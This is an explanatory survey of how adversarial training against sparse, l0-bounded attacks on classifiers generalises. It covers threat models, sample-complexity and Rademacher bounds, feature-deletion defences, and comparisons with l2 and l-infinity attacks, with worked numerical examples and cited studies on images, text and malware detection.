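# How adversarial training against sparse (l0-bounded) attacks generalises

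## Sparse attacks, adversarial training and two kinds of generalisation

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A sparse attack changes only a few parts of the input, such as a few pixels in a photograph or one word in a review, but may change each of them as much as the input format allows. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training examples and fits the classifier to the attacked versions. Its value depends on how well the classifier then handles inputs outside the training set and attackers who may use other methods. Most research on these questions concerns dense attacks, which change many coordinates of an input by small amounts. There is less research on sparse attacks, and some of the mathematics is different.

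### The threat model

Take an input x with d coordinates and a label y, either +1 or −1. The l0 distance between x and another input x′ is the number of coordinates in which they differ:

‖x − x′‖₀ = the number of i with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

The l0 distance between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ, regardless of the size of each difference. An attacker with budget k may replace x with any input at l0 distance k or less from x. The set of these inputs is the l0 ball of radius k, written B₀(x, k). In *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024) let a changed coordinate take any real value, whereas in image work the values usually have to stay between 0 and 1.

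The range of values allowed for each coordinate can determine whether a sparse attack succeeds. Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, 1, 1, 1, −3) and answers +1 whenever the weighted sum of the coordinates is zero or more. The input x = (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0), with true label +1, scores 3.5. If coordinates must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker's best single change is to raise the last one from 0 to 1, which lowers the score to 0.5 and leaves the answer correct. Setting the first coordinate to 0 as well lowers the score to −0.5, so the classifier withstands k = 1 on this input but fails at k = 2. If coordinates may be any real number, a single change is enough, because setting the first coordinate to −2 lowers the score to −1.5.

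The robust error of a classifier h is the probability that a fresh example has at least one misclassified input in its ball:

R(h) = E [ max over x′ in B₀(x, k) of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ]

The ball around x contains x itself, so the robust error also counts examples that h misclassifies without an attack. The robust error on the n training examples, R̂(h), is the fraction of them that h misclassifies under at least one permitted change. Suppose a sample has four examples, all classified correctly, and the attacker needs 1, 2, 2 and 4 changes to make h misclassify them. The robust error on that sample is 0 at k = 0, 1/4 at k = 1 and 3/4 at k = 2.

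Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) means choosing, from a given class of classifiers, one with the lowest R̂. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, defines it for any perturbation set, meaning any rule that fixes which inputs the attacker may substitute for x; the l0 ball is one such rule. Montasser treats adversarial training as practised on neural networks as a heuristic for RERM. The trainer looks for network parameters θ that solve

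min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ᵢ in B₀(xᵢ, k) of L(θ; x′ᵢ, yᵢ)

where L is a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, that stands in for the count of errors. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the trainer's. For deep networks neither has a practical exact solution: Zhong and Liu, in *Sparse-PGD*, cite a proof that the whole problem is at least NP-complete.

### Where sparse changes arise

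Some sparse changes are physical, such as Zhong and Liu's examples of broken pixels on an LED screen that fool an object detector and stickers on a road sign that mislead a driving system. The smallest sparse attack on a digital image changes one pixel (k = 1). In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used an evolutionary search to find a pixel whose change would make a network misclassify the image. They succeeded on 68.36% of test images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on 16.04% of those from ImageNet, whose photographs are larger.

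In text, the coordinates are words. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) studies an attacker who may replace one word, as long as the sentence stays fluent and keeps its meaning. *S-GBT* (2026) considers attacks that replace several words with others of similar meaning. Both attacks allow only a few changes and a short list of replacements, so the perturbation set is much smaller than a full l0 ball over the vocabulary.

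Malware detectors often represent a program as a long list of yes-or-no features, so changing a coordinate means flipping a feature. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware contest with 1,461,078 such features and attack budgets of 25, 50 and 100 flips, all less than 0.01% of the features. In one track, the attacker could edit the feature list directly. In the other, the attacker had to alter the application itself and keep it working, which rules out many flips. Small budgets can be enough to evade detection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested defences that include a detector for tampered inputs. They broke four of them in over 90% of cases with fewer than 10 changed features, and in every case with 20. Another defence, PAD-SMA, did better, with 36.34% of attacks succeeding with fewer than 10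 changes.

Sparse attacks on tabular records, such as database rows, can change a larger share of the features. In *CaFA* (2025), where attacks must respect the database's constraints, successful attacks changed 15–30% of the features on average. A bound that is informative only when k is a tiny fraction of d would be of little use there.

An attack's budget can be counted in pixels or in coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 coordinates, because each pixel has three colour channels. Zhong and Liu count a pixel once, however many of its channels change, as do most image experiments. A budget of 20 pixels therefore allows every attack on 20 coordinates, and a budget of 60 coordinates allows every attack on 20 pixels. For patches, rows or columns, Zhong and Liu count the smallest number of groups that covers all the changed coordinates. A 5-by-5 patch contains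 25 pixels, so a classifier that withstands every change to 25 pixels also withstands every change to one such patch. A classifier that withstands every such patch may still fail when the 25 changed pixels are scattered across the image.

### New data and other attacks

Suppose a developer has finished adversarial training and the classifier does well on its training examples under the training attack. Call that attack A, and let R̂_A be the share of training examples on which the final classifier errs when A picks the perturbation. The robust error that matters in use then splits exactly:

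R = R̂_A + (R̂ − R̂_A) + (R − R̂)

The difference R − R̂ concerns generalisation to new data, because it compares fresh examples with training examples under the worst permitted perturbation of each. The difference R̂ − R̂_A concerns generalisation to other attacks. It is the share of training examples for which a successful perturbation exists but A fails to find one, so it is never negative.

Theoretical analyses normally remove the attack term by assumption. Delgosha and colleagues assume that the adversary used in training always finds the inner maximum, so R̂_A equals R̂. If this attack fails to break a training example, no other attack with the same budget can break it. The remaining question is how well robustness generalises from the training examples to new ones. The assumption does not cover attackers with a larger budget or dense attacks, because their perturbation sets are different.

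In practice the attack term can be much larger than the others. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports on a network trained on CIFAR-10 against a sparse attack with a single gradient step and a budget of 20 pixels. Under that same attack the network classified 90.4% of images correctly. Under Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), a set of much stronger sparse attacks with the same budget, it classified none correctly. Its accuracy on clean images was only 77.5%, so the one-step changes made images easier for it to classify. The network had learned something about the one-step attack without becoming robust to the full l0 ball, the set of all changes within the budget. Training with a 20-step attack instead raised accuracy under sAA to 36.2%. More training images would not have helped the first network, because its failure was not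 caused by the sample size.

Generalisation to new data is also difficult. Montasser cites 2018 experiments by Schmidt and colleagues in which adversarially trained models had low robust error on the training sample but high robust error on new data. A test score under a named attack reflects both terms. Because the attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model, the score can overstate true robustness but cannot understate it, apart from sampling noise in the test set.

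### From counting labellings to a bound

The number of training examples needed to make R − R̂ small is related to the sample complexity of the learning problem, which is the number a learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is within ε of the best error in the class, whatever the distribution of the data. Delgosha and colleagues call a class robustly PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner that outputs a member of the class can achieve this for robust error with a finite number of examples.

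A class such as all linear classifiers has infinitely many members, so counting them is not useful. But many of them give the same labels to n given points. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on n points. For example, the rules "answer 1 when x is at least a", with a free to vary, produce n + 1 labellings of n distinct points on a line. *VC Dimension* (Kandasamy, Pence and Calle-Saldarriaga, 2023) adds the reversed rules, "answer 1 when x is below a". The combined class produces all four labellings of two points but only six of the eight labellings of three points, because no rule of either type can give the middle point a different label from both of the others.

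The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 2 for the two-way threshold rules. For linear classifiers in d dimensions it is d + 1 if they have an intercept and d if they do not. Sauer's lemma, which Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, proves by induction, turns this one number into a limit on the growth function: once n is at least v,

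Π(n) ≤ (en / v)^v

A class with finite VC dimension therefore produces only polynomially many labellings as the sample grows. If the dimension is infinite, Π(n) equals 2ⁿ for every n.

The link between labellings and error runs through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Toss a coin for each of the n points to give it a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, let the class pick the member f that best matches the signs, and average over tosses and samples:

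Rad(n) = E [ max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ]

Here f takes the values ±1. A single fixed function scores 0, and a class that can reproduce every pattern of signs scores 1.

Mohri's derivation starts from the largest gap, over the whole class, between true error and training error. Changing one training example moves this gap by at most 1/n, so on most samples it stays close to its average. To bound the average, compare the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Swapping an example with its counterpart leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a random choice of swaps amounts to a set of random signs. The average gap is consequently no larger than the Rademacher complexity. On n points the class has at most Π(n) distinct patterns to try against the signs, and Massart's lemma limits the average score of the best of N patterns to √(2 log N / n). With probability at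 least 1 − δ, every h in the class then satisfies

error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √(2 log Π(n) / n) + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

with natural logarithms. For v = 10 and n = 10,000, Sauer's lemma makes the middle term about 0.13; with a million examples it drops to about 0.016. When Π(n) = 2ⁿ the term is about 1.18 at every sample size, and the bound is empty. Because the inequality holds for all members of the class at once, it also covers the one that training selects. That classifier has a training error no higher than that of the best member, so its true error can exceed the best by only a similar amount.

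In ordinary learning, as Kandasamy and colleagues point out, a class produces exactly as many patterns of right and wrong answers on a labelled sample as it produces labellings. This is no longer true with robust error, because a classifier fails at x if it errs anywhere in the ball around x. We must instead count the patterns of the robust loss, and their number can differ widely from Π(n). *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the extremes for strings of d bits. At budget 0, the VC dimension of the robust loss is the ordinary one. At budget d − 1 it is at most 2 for any class, and at budget d it is 1, because the attacker can then reach the same inputs from every example. Such a low dimension does not imply high accuracy. If an attacker may substitute any input, only a constant classifier is immune, and it is wrong on every example of the other class.

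### Feature deletion, the first version of the problem

Training against a bounded number of altered coordinates is older than the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered an adversary who deletes up to K features from each example at test time by setting them to zero. Their motivating examples were dead camera pixels, failed sensors and spam whose vocabulary keeps changing. For a linear classifier, the worst case can be found exactly by deleting the K features with the largest values of y wⱼ xⱼ, since these contribute most to the correct answer. They put this worst case into the training objective of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and obtained a convex quadratic program. With n examples and d features, this program has on the order of nd variables, compared with n + d for an ordinary support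 vector machine.

They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse, with 50 training images per digit and up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted. As more pixels were deleted, its error rose more slowly than the ordinary machine's. Because the test deletions were random, the experiment shows that worst-case training helps against accidental damage, but not how well the classifier handles an adversary who chooses the deletions. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, later objected that worst-case deletion is very unlikely in practice, and trained on the average over random deletions instead. Their objection is strong for failing sensors but much weaker for spam or malware, where somebody is choosing the changes.

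Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, gave each feature a value and let the adversary delete any set whose total value stayed under a limit. When every value is 1, this is again a limit on the number of features the adversary can delete. They capped the size of each weight, which forces the classifier to rely on many features. In a synthetic test, they added two copies of the label to the data as extra features and removed both at test time. The ordinary support vector machine's error rose to 47.7%, while their classifier's error stayed at 22%, close to the 20% of labels they had flipped at random. They had specified in advance that those two features were the valuable ones, which made the task easier for their method. Their methods also did better than the ordinary machine against a greedy adversary on spam and digit data.

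Their paper also gives early generalisation bounds for this setting. The bound for one of their two algorithms uses the expected hinge loss under the worst deletion, where hinge loss is a convex upper bound on the error count. This expected loss exceeds the best achievable with capped weights by at most a constant times √((d + 1 + log(2/δ)) / n), so the number of examples needed, n, grows in proportion to the number of features, d.

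Deletion is a much weaker attack than arbitrary replacement, because the adversary can only set a limited number of coordinates to zero. In the example above, the most dangerous coordinate was the last, which was already zero, so deleting it changes nothing. Three deletions from that input leave a score of 0.5 and a correct answer, whereas two replacements within the range 0 to 1 were enough to make the answer wrong. Against a spam filter, deletion can only remove telltale words, while replacement can also insert innocent ones.

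Dekel and Shamir analysed an intermediate case, in which the adversary picks the features but their new values are random, with mean zero and between −1 and 1. Random values partly cancel, so the harm from k of them grows only like √k, and a classifier with a sufficient margin tolerates such corruption about as well as deletion. An attacker who also chooses the values can make all k shift the classifier's score in the same direction, so the harm grows like k. If the values are unbounded, the attacker can make any linear classifier misclassify any input by changing any single feature with a nonzero weight.

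## How sparse attacks differ from l2 and l-infinity attacks

A dense attack is limited in the size of its change rather than the number of coordinates it alters. If δ is the difference between the altered input and the original, an l2 attack of size ε may use any δ whose Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), is at most ε. An l-infinity attack of size ε may change every coordinate by up to ε. These sets of allowed inputs differ in shape from the l0 ball, and many proofs about adversarial training depend on the shape of the allowed set.

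### The shapes of the perturbation sets

An l2 attacker can reach any point in a ball centred on x, and an l-infinity attacker can reach any point in a cube centred on x with sides of length 2ε. Both sets are bounded, and both are convex, which means the line segment between any two points in the set stays inside it.

The l0 ball is a collection of flat slices through x, one for each choice of k coordinates to vary while the others keep their original values. An image of 784 pixels has about 2 × 10²² such slices when k = 10. Each slice is a k-dimensional box if coordinates must stay between 0 and 1, and extends without limit if they can take any real value. The ball is not convex in either case. With k = 1, an attacker may raise the first pixel by 1 or the second pixel by 1, but the midpoint raises both by a half, which exceeds the budget of one pixel. Delgosha and colleagues list this non-convexity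 and the combinatorial choice of coordinates among the reasons why standard proof techniques for dense attacks do not carry over. The training loss is also rougher than for dense attacks, so Zhong and colleagues smooth it.

The usual convex substitute for a limit on the number of changes is a limit on the l1 norm, the sum of the |δᵢ|. If no coordinate can move by more than 1, then k changes have an l1 norm of at most k. The smallest convex set containing all such changes consists of every δ with l1 norm at most k and no entry larger than 1 in magnitude. A linear function over this set reaches its maximum at one of the original sparse changes, so the substitution doesn't make the worst-case attack on a linear classifier any stronger. The substitute is less exact on real images because a mid-grey pixel can move by only a half, so an l1 limit of 10 allows 20 such pixels to be changed fully to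 black or white.

For a neural network the substitution can matter much more, since the l1 set also contains dense changes. An l1 budget of 10 lets an attacker shift all 784 pixels by about 0.013 each. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much l1 attacks depend on large changes to a few coordinates by capping the change to each coordinate while keeping the total l1 budget fixed. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and normally trained model, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success. In one CIFAR-100 case with a cap of only 2/255, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of images, compared with 97.4% without a cap. A tighter cap cannot help an ideal attacker, so the small rise comes from the search procedure. Using the full l1 budget of 4 under that cap requires changing at least 510 of the 3,072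 coordinates. A high success rate for an l1 attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is vulnerable to sparse changes. Adversarially trained models varied more in how they responded to the cap.

Some of this work uses "sparse" more loosely. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) call a perturbation sparse if a few pixels carry most of the change, even if many others change slightly. Such a perturbation can exceed any small l0 budget k. They found the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness at norms with p between 1.3 and 1.5.

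### What each attack costs a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier gives an input x the score Σ wᵢxᵢ. Its margin on an example with label y is y Σ wᵢxᵢ, which is positive when the classifier is correct. Adding an attack δ to x changes the margin by y Σ wᵢδᵢ, and the attacker wants this change to be as negative as possible.

An l-infinity attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the |wᵢ|. The best l2 attack changes the coordinates in proportion to their weights, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. In general, the best attack of size ε in a given norm lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of Σ wᵢuᵢ over all changes u of size 1 in the attack's norm. The dual of the l_r norm is the l_r* norm with 1/r + 1/r* = 1, so the dual of l-infinity is l1, and l2 is its own dual.

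A sparse attacker on [0,1]^d cannot move any coordinate by more than 1, so changing coordinate i costs the classifier at most |wᵢ|. The best k changes cost at most

T_k(w) = the sum of the k largest |wᵢ|

The exact loss of margin depends on the input. In the earlier example, the weights were (2, 1, 1, 1, −3), so T₂ was 5, and the input was (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0). The first coordinate can fall only from 0.5 to 0, so the two worst changes lower the margin by 3 + 1 = 4. The range of the inputs restricts dense attacks too. In the formula that Duhme and colleagues use for the worst linear change inside [0,1]^d, each coordinate stops when it reaches 0 or 1. If inputs can lie anywhere in ℝ^d, dense attacks are still limited, but a sparse attacker can lower the margin by any amount.

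To compare the attacks, take 784 pixels and weights with an l2 norm of 1, spread equally over different numbers of pixels:

| Pixels with nonzero weight | Size of each weight | Margin lost to l-infinity, ε = 0.1 | Margin lost to l2, ε = 1 | Most margin lost to l0, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1/28 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 49 | 1/7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Concentrating the weights on four pixels instead of spreading them over 784 cuts the loss under the l-infinity attack by a factor of 14 and raises the possible loss under the sparse attack more than fivefold. It does not change the loss under the l2 attack. Training against l-infinity attacks should therefore favour a few large weights, while training against sparse attacks should favour many small ones.

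The best weights against each attack depend on how information about the label is distributed across the coordinates. Let μᵢ be the average of y xᵢ, so that the average margin is Σ wᵢμᵢ, and require this average to equal 1. The weights that lose least to an l-infinity attack are zero except on the coordinate with the largest |μᵢ|. For a sparse attack with k = 1, the bound T₁ is smallest when all weights have the same size and take their signs from the μᵢ. For an l2 attack, the best weights are proportional to μ. If a single coordinate carries all the information, spreading the weights does not help, and changing that coordinate can remove all the information the classifier has about the label.

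### Sparse gradients from l-infinity training

Near any input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the input gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate. If the linear formula approximately holds for networks, l-infinity training should shrink the l1 norm of these gradients and leave many entries close to zero.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The training objective adds two penalties to the ordinary loss: ε times a measure of how much the score can worsen per unit of attack size, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. The sample and the network grow while both penalties shrink at matching rates. In the limit, training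 selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible clean loss, one that minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient plus a measure of the function's complexity. For l-infinity attacks the dual norm is l1, and penalising an l1 norm tends to produce entries that are exactly zero. For a linear classifier the combined penalty is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, where α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size.

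Their experiments used much deeper networks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training against l-infinity attacks lowered the l1 norm of the gradients and raised the share of entries near zero, even at small attack sizes that left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Neither training against l2 attacks nor weight decay made the gradients sparser. The l2 result is a useful control because, in the linear formula, l2 attacks are equally effective against spread and concentrated weights with the same l2 norm.

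The theorem covers only two classes and one hidden layer, and its objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular loss functions. The experiments test only the l-infinity half of the prediction, since none of the networks was trained against sparse attacks. The gradient is also a weaker guide to robustness against sparse attacks, because it describes small changes around an input, while a sparse attacker may change a pixel from black to white, far outside the region where the linear approximation holds. A gradient concentrated on a few pixels is a reason to suspect weakness against sparse attacks, but measuring that weakness requires attacking the network.

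### Why a few coordinates may be enough to fool a network

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that sparse attacks should succeed against almost any ReLU network when inputs can take any real value. By their argument, changing about m + 1 coordinates should be enough to make a network with m output classes predict whichever wrong class the attacker wants, whatever the network's depth.

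The argument starts with a simpler problem, in which 20 hyperplanes divide the input space into about a million regions and an attacker wants to move from one region to another. Each region corresponds to a pattern of 20 signs, which show which side of each hyperplane it lies on. The attacker needs a direction that pushes all 20 values towards the target region's signs, and can then move far enough along it to get there. With random hyperplanes, changing a single coordinate is likely to provide the right pattern only if the input has about a million coordinates. Changing two coordinates in different proportions gives 40 patterns for every pair. In a test with 250 coordinates, the pairs covered about 35% of all patterns, and coverage rose quickly towards 100% with more coordinates.

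A ReLU network is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into regions and applies a fixed linear map within each. Shamir and colleagues use this to construct an attack:

1. Choose any input z of the target class and draw a straight line from x to z. The network maps this line to a path of outputs that ends at the output for z.
2. Return to x and freeze all but m of its coordinates.
3. Change the m free coordinates so that the output follows the same path. Within one region, this means solving m linear equations in m unknowns.
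4. At the border of a region, solve the equations for the next region and continue with the same coordinates.

The attack may take a very large number of steps, but the final input differs from x in at most m coordinates. An l2 budget would not allow so many steps, because their changes can add up to a large distance.

The construction can fail in three ways. First, the equations may have no solution, but this has probability zero for matrices of random real numbers. Second, when the attacker reaches a border, the solution for the next region may point straight back. One extra free coordinate avoids this, which is why the count is m + 1. Third, the steps may keep getting shorter and never reach the end of the path. Shamir and colleagues could not rule this out, so their argument is not a complete proof.

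They tested it on a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they could make the network classify a 7 as any other digit. They found no successful attack with 10 pixels. Many of the 1,000 runs failed to converge, but the attacker needs only one successful run.

The argument places no limits on the pixel values. For inputs confined to a unit cube, Shamir and colleagues cite a guarantee that needs many more changed pixels, on the order of √d, and does not let the attacker choose which wrong class the classifier outputs. The argument also assumes that the equations can be solved in every region. Delgosha and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that all piecewise-linear classifiers fail completely against sparse attacks. The truncated inner product, which drops the k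 largest and k smallest products wᵢxᵢ before summing, is piecewise linear, but once an attacker makes a coordinate extreme enough, that coordinate's product drops out of the sum and further changes to it do not affect the score.

Shamir and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training should not affect the existence of these examples, but results on images with bounded pixel values give reason to doubt this. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and colleagues trained with a 20-step attack was still 36.2% accurate under 20-pixel attacks, although by the m + 1 rule, changing 11 coordinates should be enough for ten classes. The attacks may have missed successful perturbations for some of those images. Even so, the rule is better read as a result about unbounded inputs than as a prediction about photographs.

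### How many examples dense robustness can require

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be hard to learn from a limited sample. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this for l-infinity attacks with a simple model of the data. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The unknown vector θ has l2 norm √d, where d is the input dimension, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

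In this model, a single example (x, y) is enough to learn an accurate classifier. With high probability, the classifier with weights w = yx errs on at most 1% of new examples. Each coordinate of w is mostly noise, but the weak signals in all d coordinates add up.

An l-infinity attack exploits the noise in the weights. Suppose d = 10,000, every θᵢ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The average margin of the one-example classifier is about 10,000, with a standard deviation near 2,550, so clean errors are rare. But the noise makes ‖w‖₁ about 40,700, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by about 10,200, more than its average. Averaging yx over 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The l1 norm then drops to about 11,700, and the same attack lowers the margin by only about 2,900.

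In general, Schmidt and colleagues prove that the averaged classifier has robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Below that range one example is still enough. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With σ equal to a constant times d^(1/4) and θ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, any algorithm has expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if

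n ≤ c ε²√d / log d

for some constant c. An error of 1/2 is what a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer.

The proof depends on what a learner can know about θ after n examples. Given those examples, new positive examples follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the learner's estimate z̄, and new negative examples follow the same distribution centred on −z̄. When n is small, every coordinate of z̄ is close to zero. If every coordinate is within ε of zero, the attacker can subtract z̄ from each positive example and add it to each negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

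A sparse attacker cannot use this perturbation because it changes every coordinate. The one-example classifier above is also much less vulnerable to a sparse attacker who can move each coordinate by at most 1. Changing ten coordinates lowers its margin by at most about 180, the sum of its ten largest weights, while its average margin is 10,000. The √d increase in sample size is therefore a result about dense attacks and does not automatically apply to sparse ones.

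In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, which uses binary data, the difference is reversed. Each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). One example is again enough to learn a classifier that does well on clean data. At the smallest such τ, linear classifiers need on the order of ε²d / log d examples to resist l-infinity attacks, provided ε is below 3τ. Adding a nonlinear step that rounds every coordinate back to +1 or −1 before classification removes this requirement. For any ε below 1, rounding undoes the attack completely, so one example is enough. Rounding does not protect against a sparse attacker, who can replace +1 with −1, a value that rounding leaves unchanged.

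The experiments followed the same pattern. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for l-infinity robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 47% on test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on training images, which is the gap Montasser cites. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

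### Rademacher bounds and the dual norm

The Gaussian result concerns one family of distributions. Rademacher complexity gives bounds for any distribution. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) applied it to linear classifiers under l-infinity attack. They limited the weights to ‖w‖_p ≤ W for some p of at least 1. Let Rad be the complexity of the class without an attack and Rad_adv the complexity of its worst-case margins. With 1/p + 1/q = 1 and a constant c between 0 and 1, they proved

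max(Rad, cεW d^(1/q)/√n) ≤ Rad_adv ≤ Rad + εW d^(1/q)/√n

The attack therefore never reduces the complexity. If p = 2, the additional term contains √d, and the lower bound shows that a better proof could not remove it. If p = 1, the factor d^(1/q) is 1, so the term does not depend on the dimension.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended this to attacks in any l_r norm with r at least 1:

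Rad_adv ≤ Rad + (εW / 2√n) · max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1)

They also proved a lower bound with the same dependence on d. The factor is 1 whenever p is no larger than r*, the exponent of the dual norm. Limiting the l2 norm of the weights therefore keeps the factor at 1 for l2 attacks, but l-infinity attacks require a limit on the l1 norm. For d = 784, n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the additional term for an l-infinity attack is 0.014 with an l2 limit and 0.0005 with an l1 limit. However, the l1 limit allows far fewer classifiers, which offsets part of this advantage.

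The proof has four steps:

1. The loss never increases with the margin, so the worst perturbation is the one that gives the smallest margin.
2. By the dual-norm rule, the smallest margin is y Σ wᵢxᵢ − ε‖w‖_r*. The penalty ε‖w‖_r* is the same for every example.
3. In the Rademacher average, each example's margin is multiplied by a random sign. The common penalty can be taken outside the sum, where it is multiplied by the average of n random signs, typically of size 1/√n.
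4. It remains to find how large ‖w‖_r* can be when ‖w‖_p is at most W. The answer is W times max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1), which is where the dimension enters.

For a sparse attack on all of ℝ^d, the proof fails at step 2 because the smallest margin is minus infinity for any nonzero w. On [0,1]^d the smallest margin is finite, but the penalty depends on how far each coordinate of x can move, so it differs between examples and step 3 fails.

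One remedy is to replace the exact penalty with its upper bound T_k(w), which is the same for all examples. The rest of the proof then works, and the largest value of T_k(w) under the limit ‖w‖_p ≤ W is W k^(1 − 1/p). The additional term becomes

W k^(1 − 1/p) / (2√n)

so the budget k takes the place of the dimension d. With an l2 limit, W = 1, n = 10,000 and k = 10, the term is 0.016, close to the 0.014 for an l-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 on 784 pixels. The sparse figure would be the same for an image with a million pixels, while the l-infinity figure would keep growing. This calculation covers only the additional term; the clean complexity may still depend on the data and their dimension.

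The remedy also weakens the bound. A small loss under the penalty T_k(w) guarantees a small loss under the real attack, so the result can still limit robust error on fresh examples. But it does not limit the gap between robust error on fresh examples and on training examples, because both errors use the exact penalty. The two penalties are equal if the attacker can move every coordinate by 1 in either direction from any starting point.

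*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) raises the same objection to earlier bounds for neural networks under dense attacks. Those bounds replace the adversarial loss with a more convenient surrogate, so they cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. That gap was large at the time, with good networks reaching robust accuracy of around 80% on training data and 60% on test data.

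Direct results for networks are less encouraging than those for linear classifiers. For networks in which only the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector) is limited, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the adversarial complexity that contains ε√(d/n). A known upper bound without attacks, under somewhat tighter limits on the weights, depends on dimension only logarithmically. Awasthi and colleagues prove an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer, but it grows with the square root of both d and the number of hidden units. Choosing a different norm for the weights does not remove this growth.

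A large complexity does not prove that a trained classifier will generalise badly, since the bound has to cover every classifier in the class. The effect of an attack also depends on how complexity is measured. Yin and colleagues note that earlier work by Cullina and colleagues showed that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not rise under attack. The results are consistent because a VC bound already grows with d on clean data, while the norm-based bound on clean data contains no explicit d.

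Yin and colleagues found the predicted effects in experiments. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images under l-infinity attack, resizing the images to 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels and rescaling them to keep each image's l2 norm the same. The gap between training and test performance grew with the number of pixels. An l1 penalty on the weights reduced the gap, both for these classifiers and for a four-layer network.

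### Which penalty to use

A later paper, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024), gives qualified support for a dual-norm penalty. It calculates the exact error of regularised linear classifiers on Gaussian data as n and d grow in a fixed ratio. It splits robust error into ordinary errors and boundary errors, which are examples that the classifier gets right until the attacker changes them. The ordinary error depends on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. The boundary error also depends on ε‖w‖_p*/‖w‖₂, where p is the norm of the attack and p* is its dual, because an attack succeeds within this distance of the decision boundary. Penalising the dual norm reduces the ratio directly. The benefit over other penalties increases with the size of the attack and matters most when data are scarce.

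The best penalty can also depend on the true model. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) studies linear regression with many more coordinates than examples. Under l2 attack, training without a penalty drives the adversarial training loss to zero, but the loss on fresh data approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. With an l1 penalty, training converges to the right answer if the true weights are sparse. Following the dual-norm rule alone would mean using an l2 penalty here, so knowledge about the data can matter more than the attack's norm when choosing a penalty.

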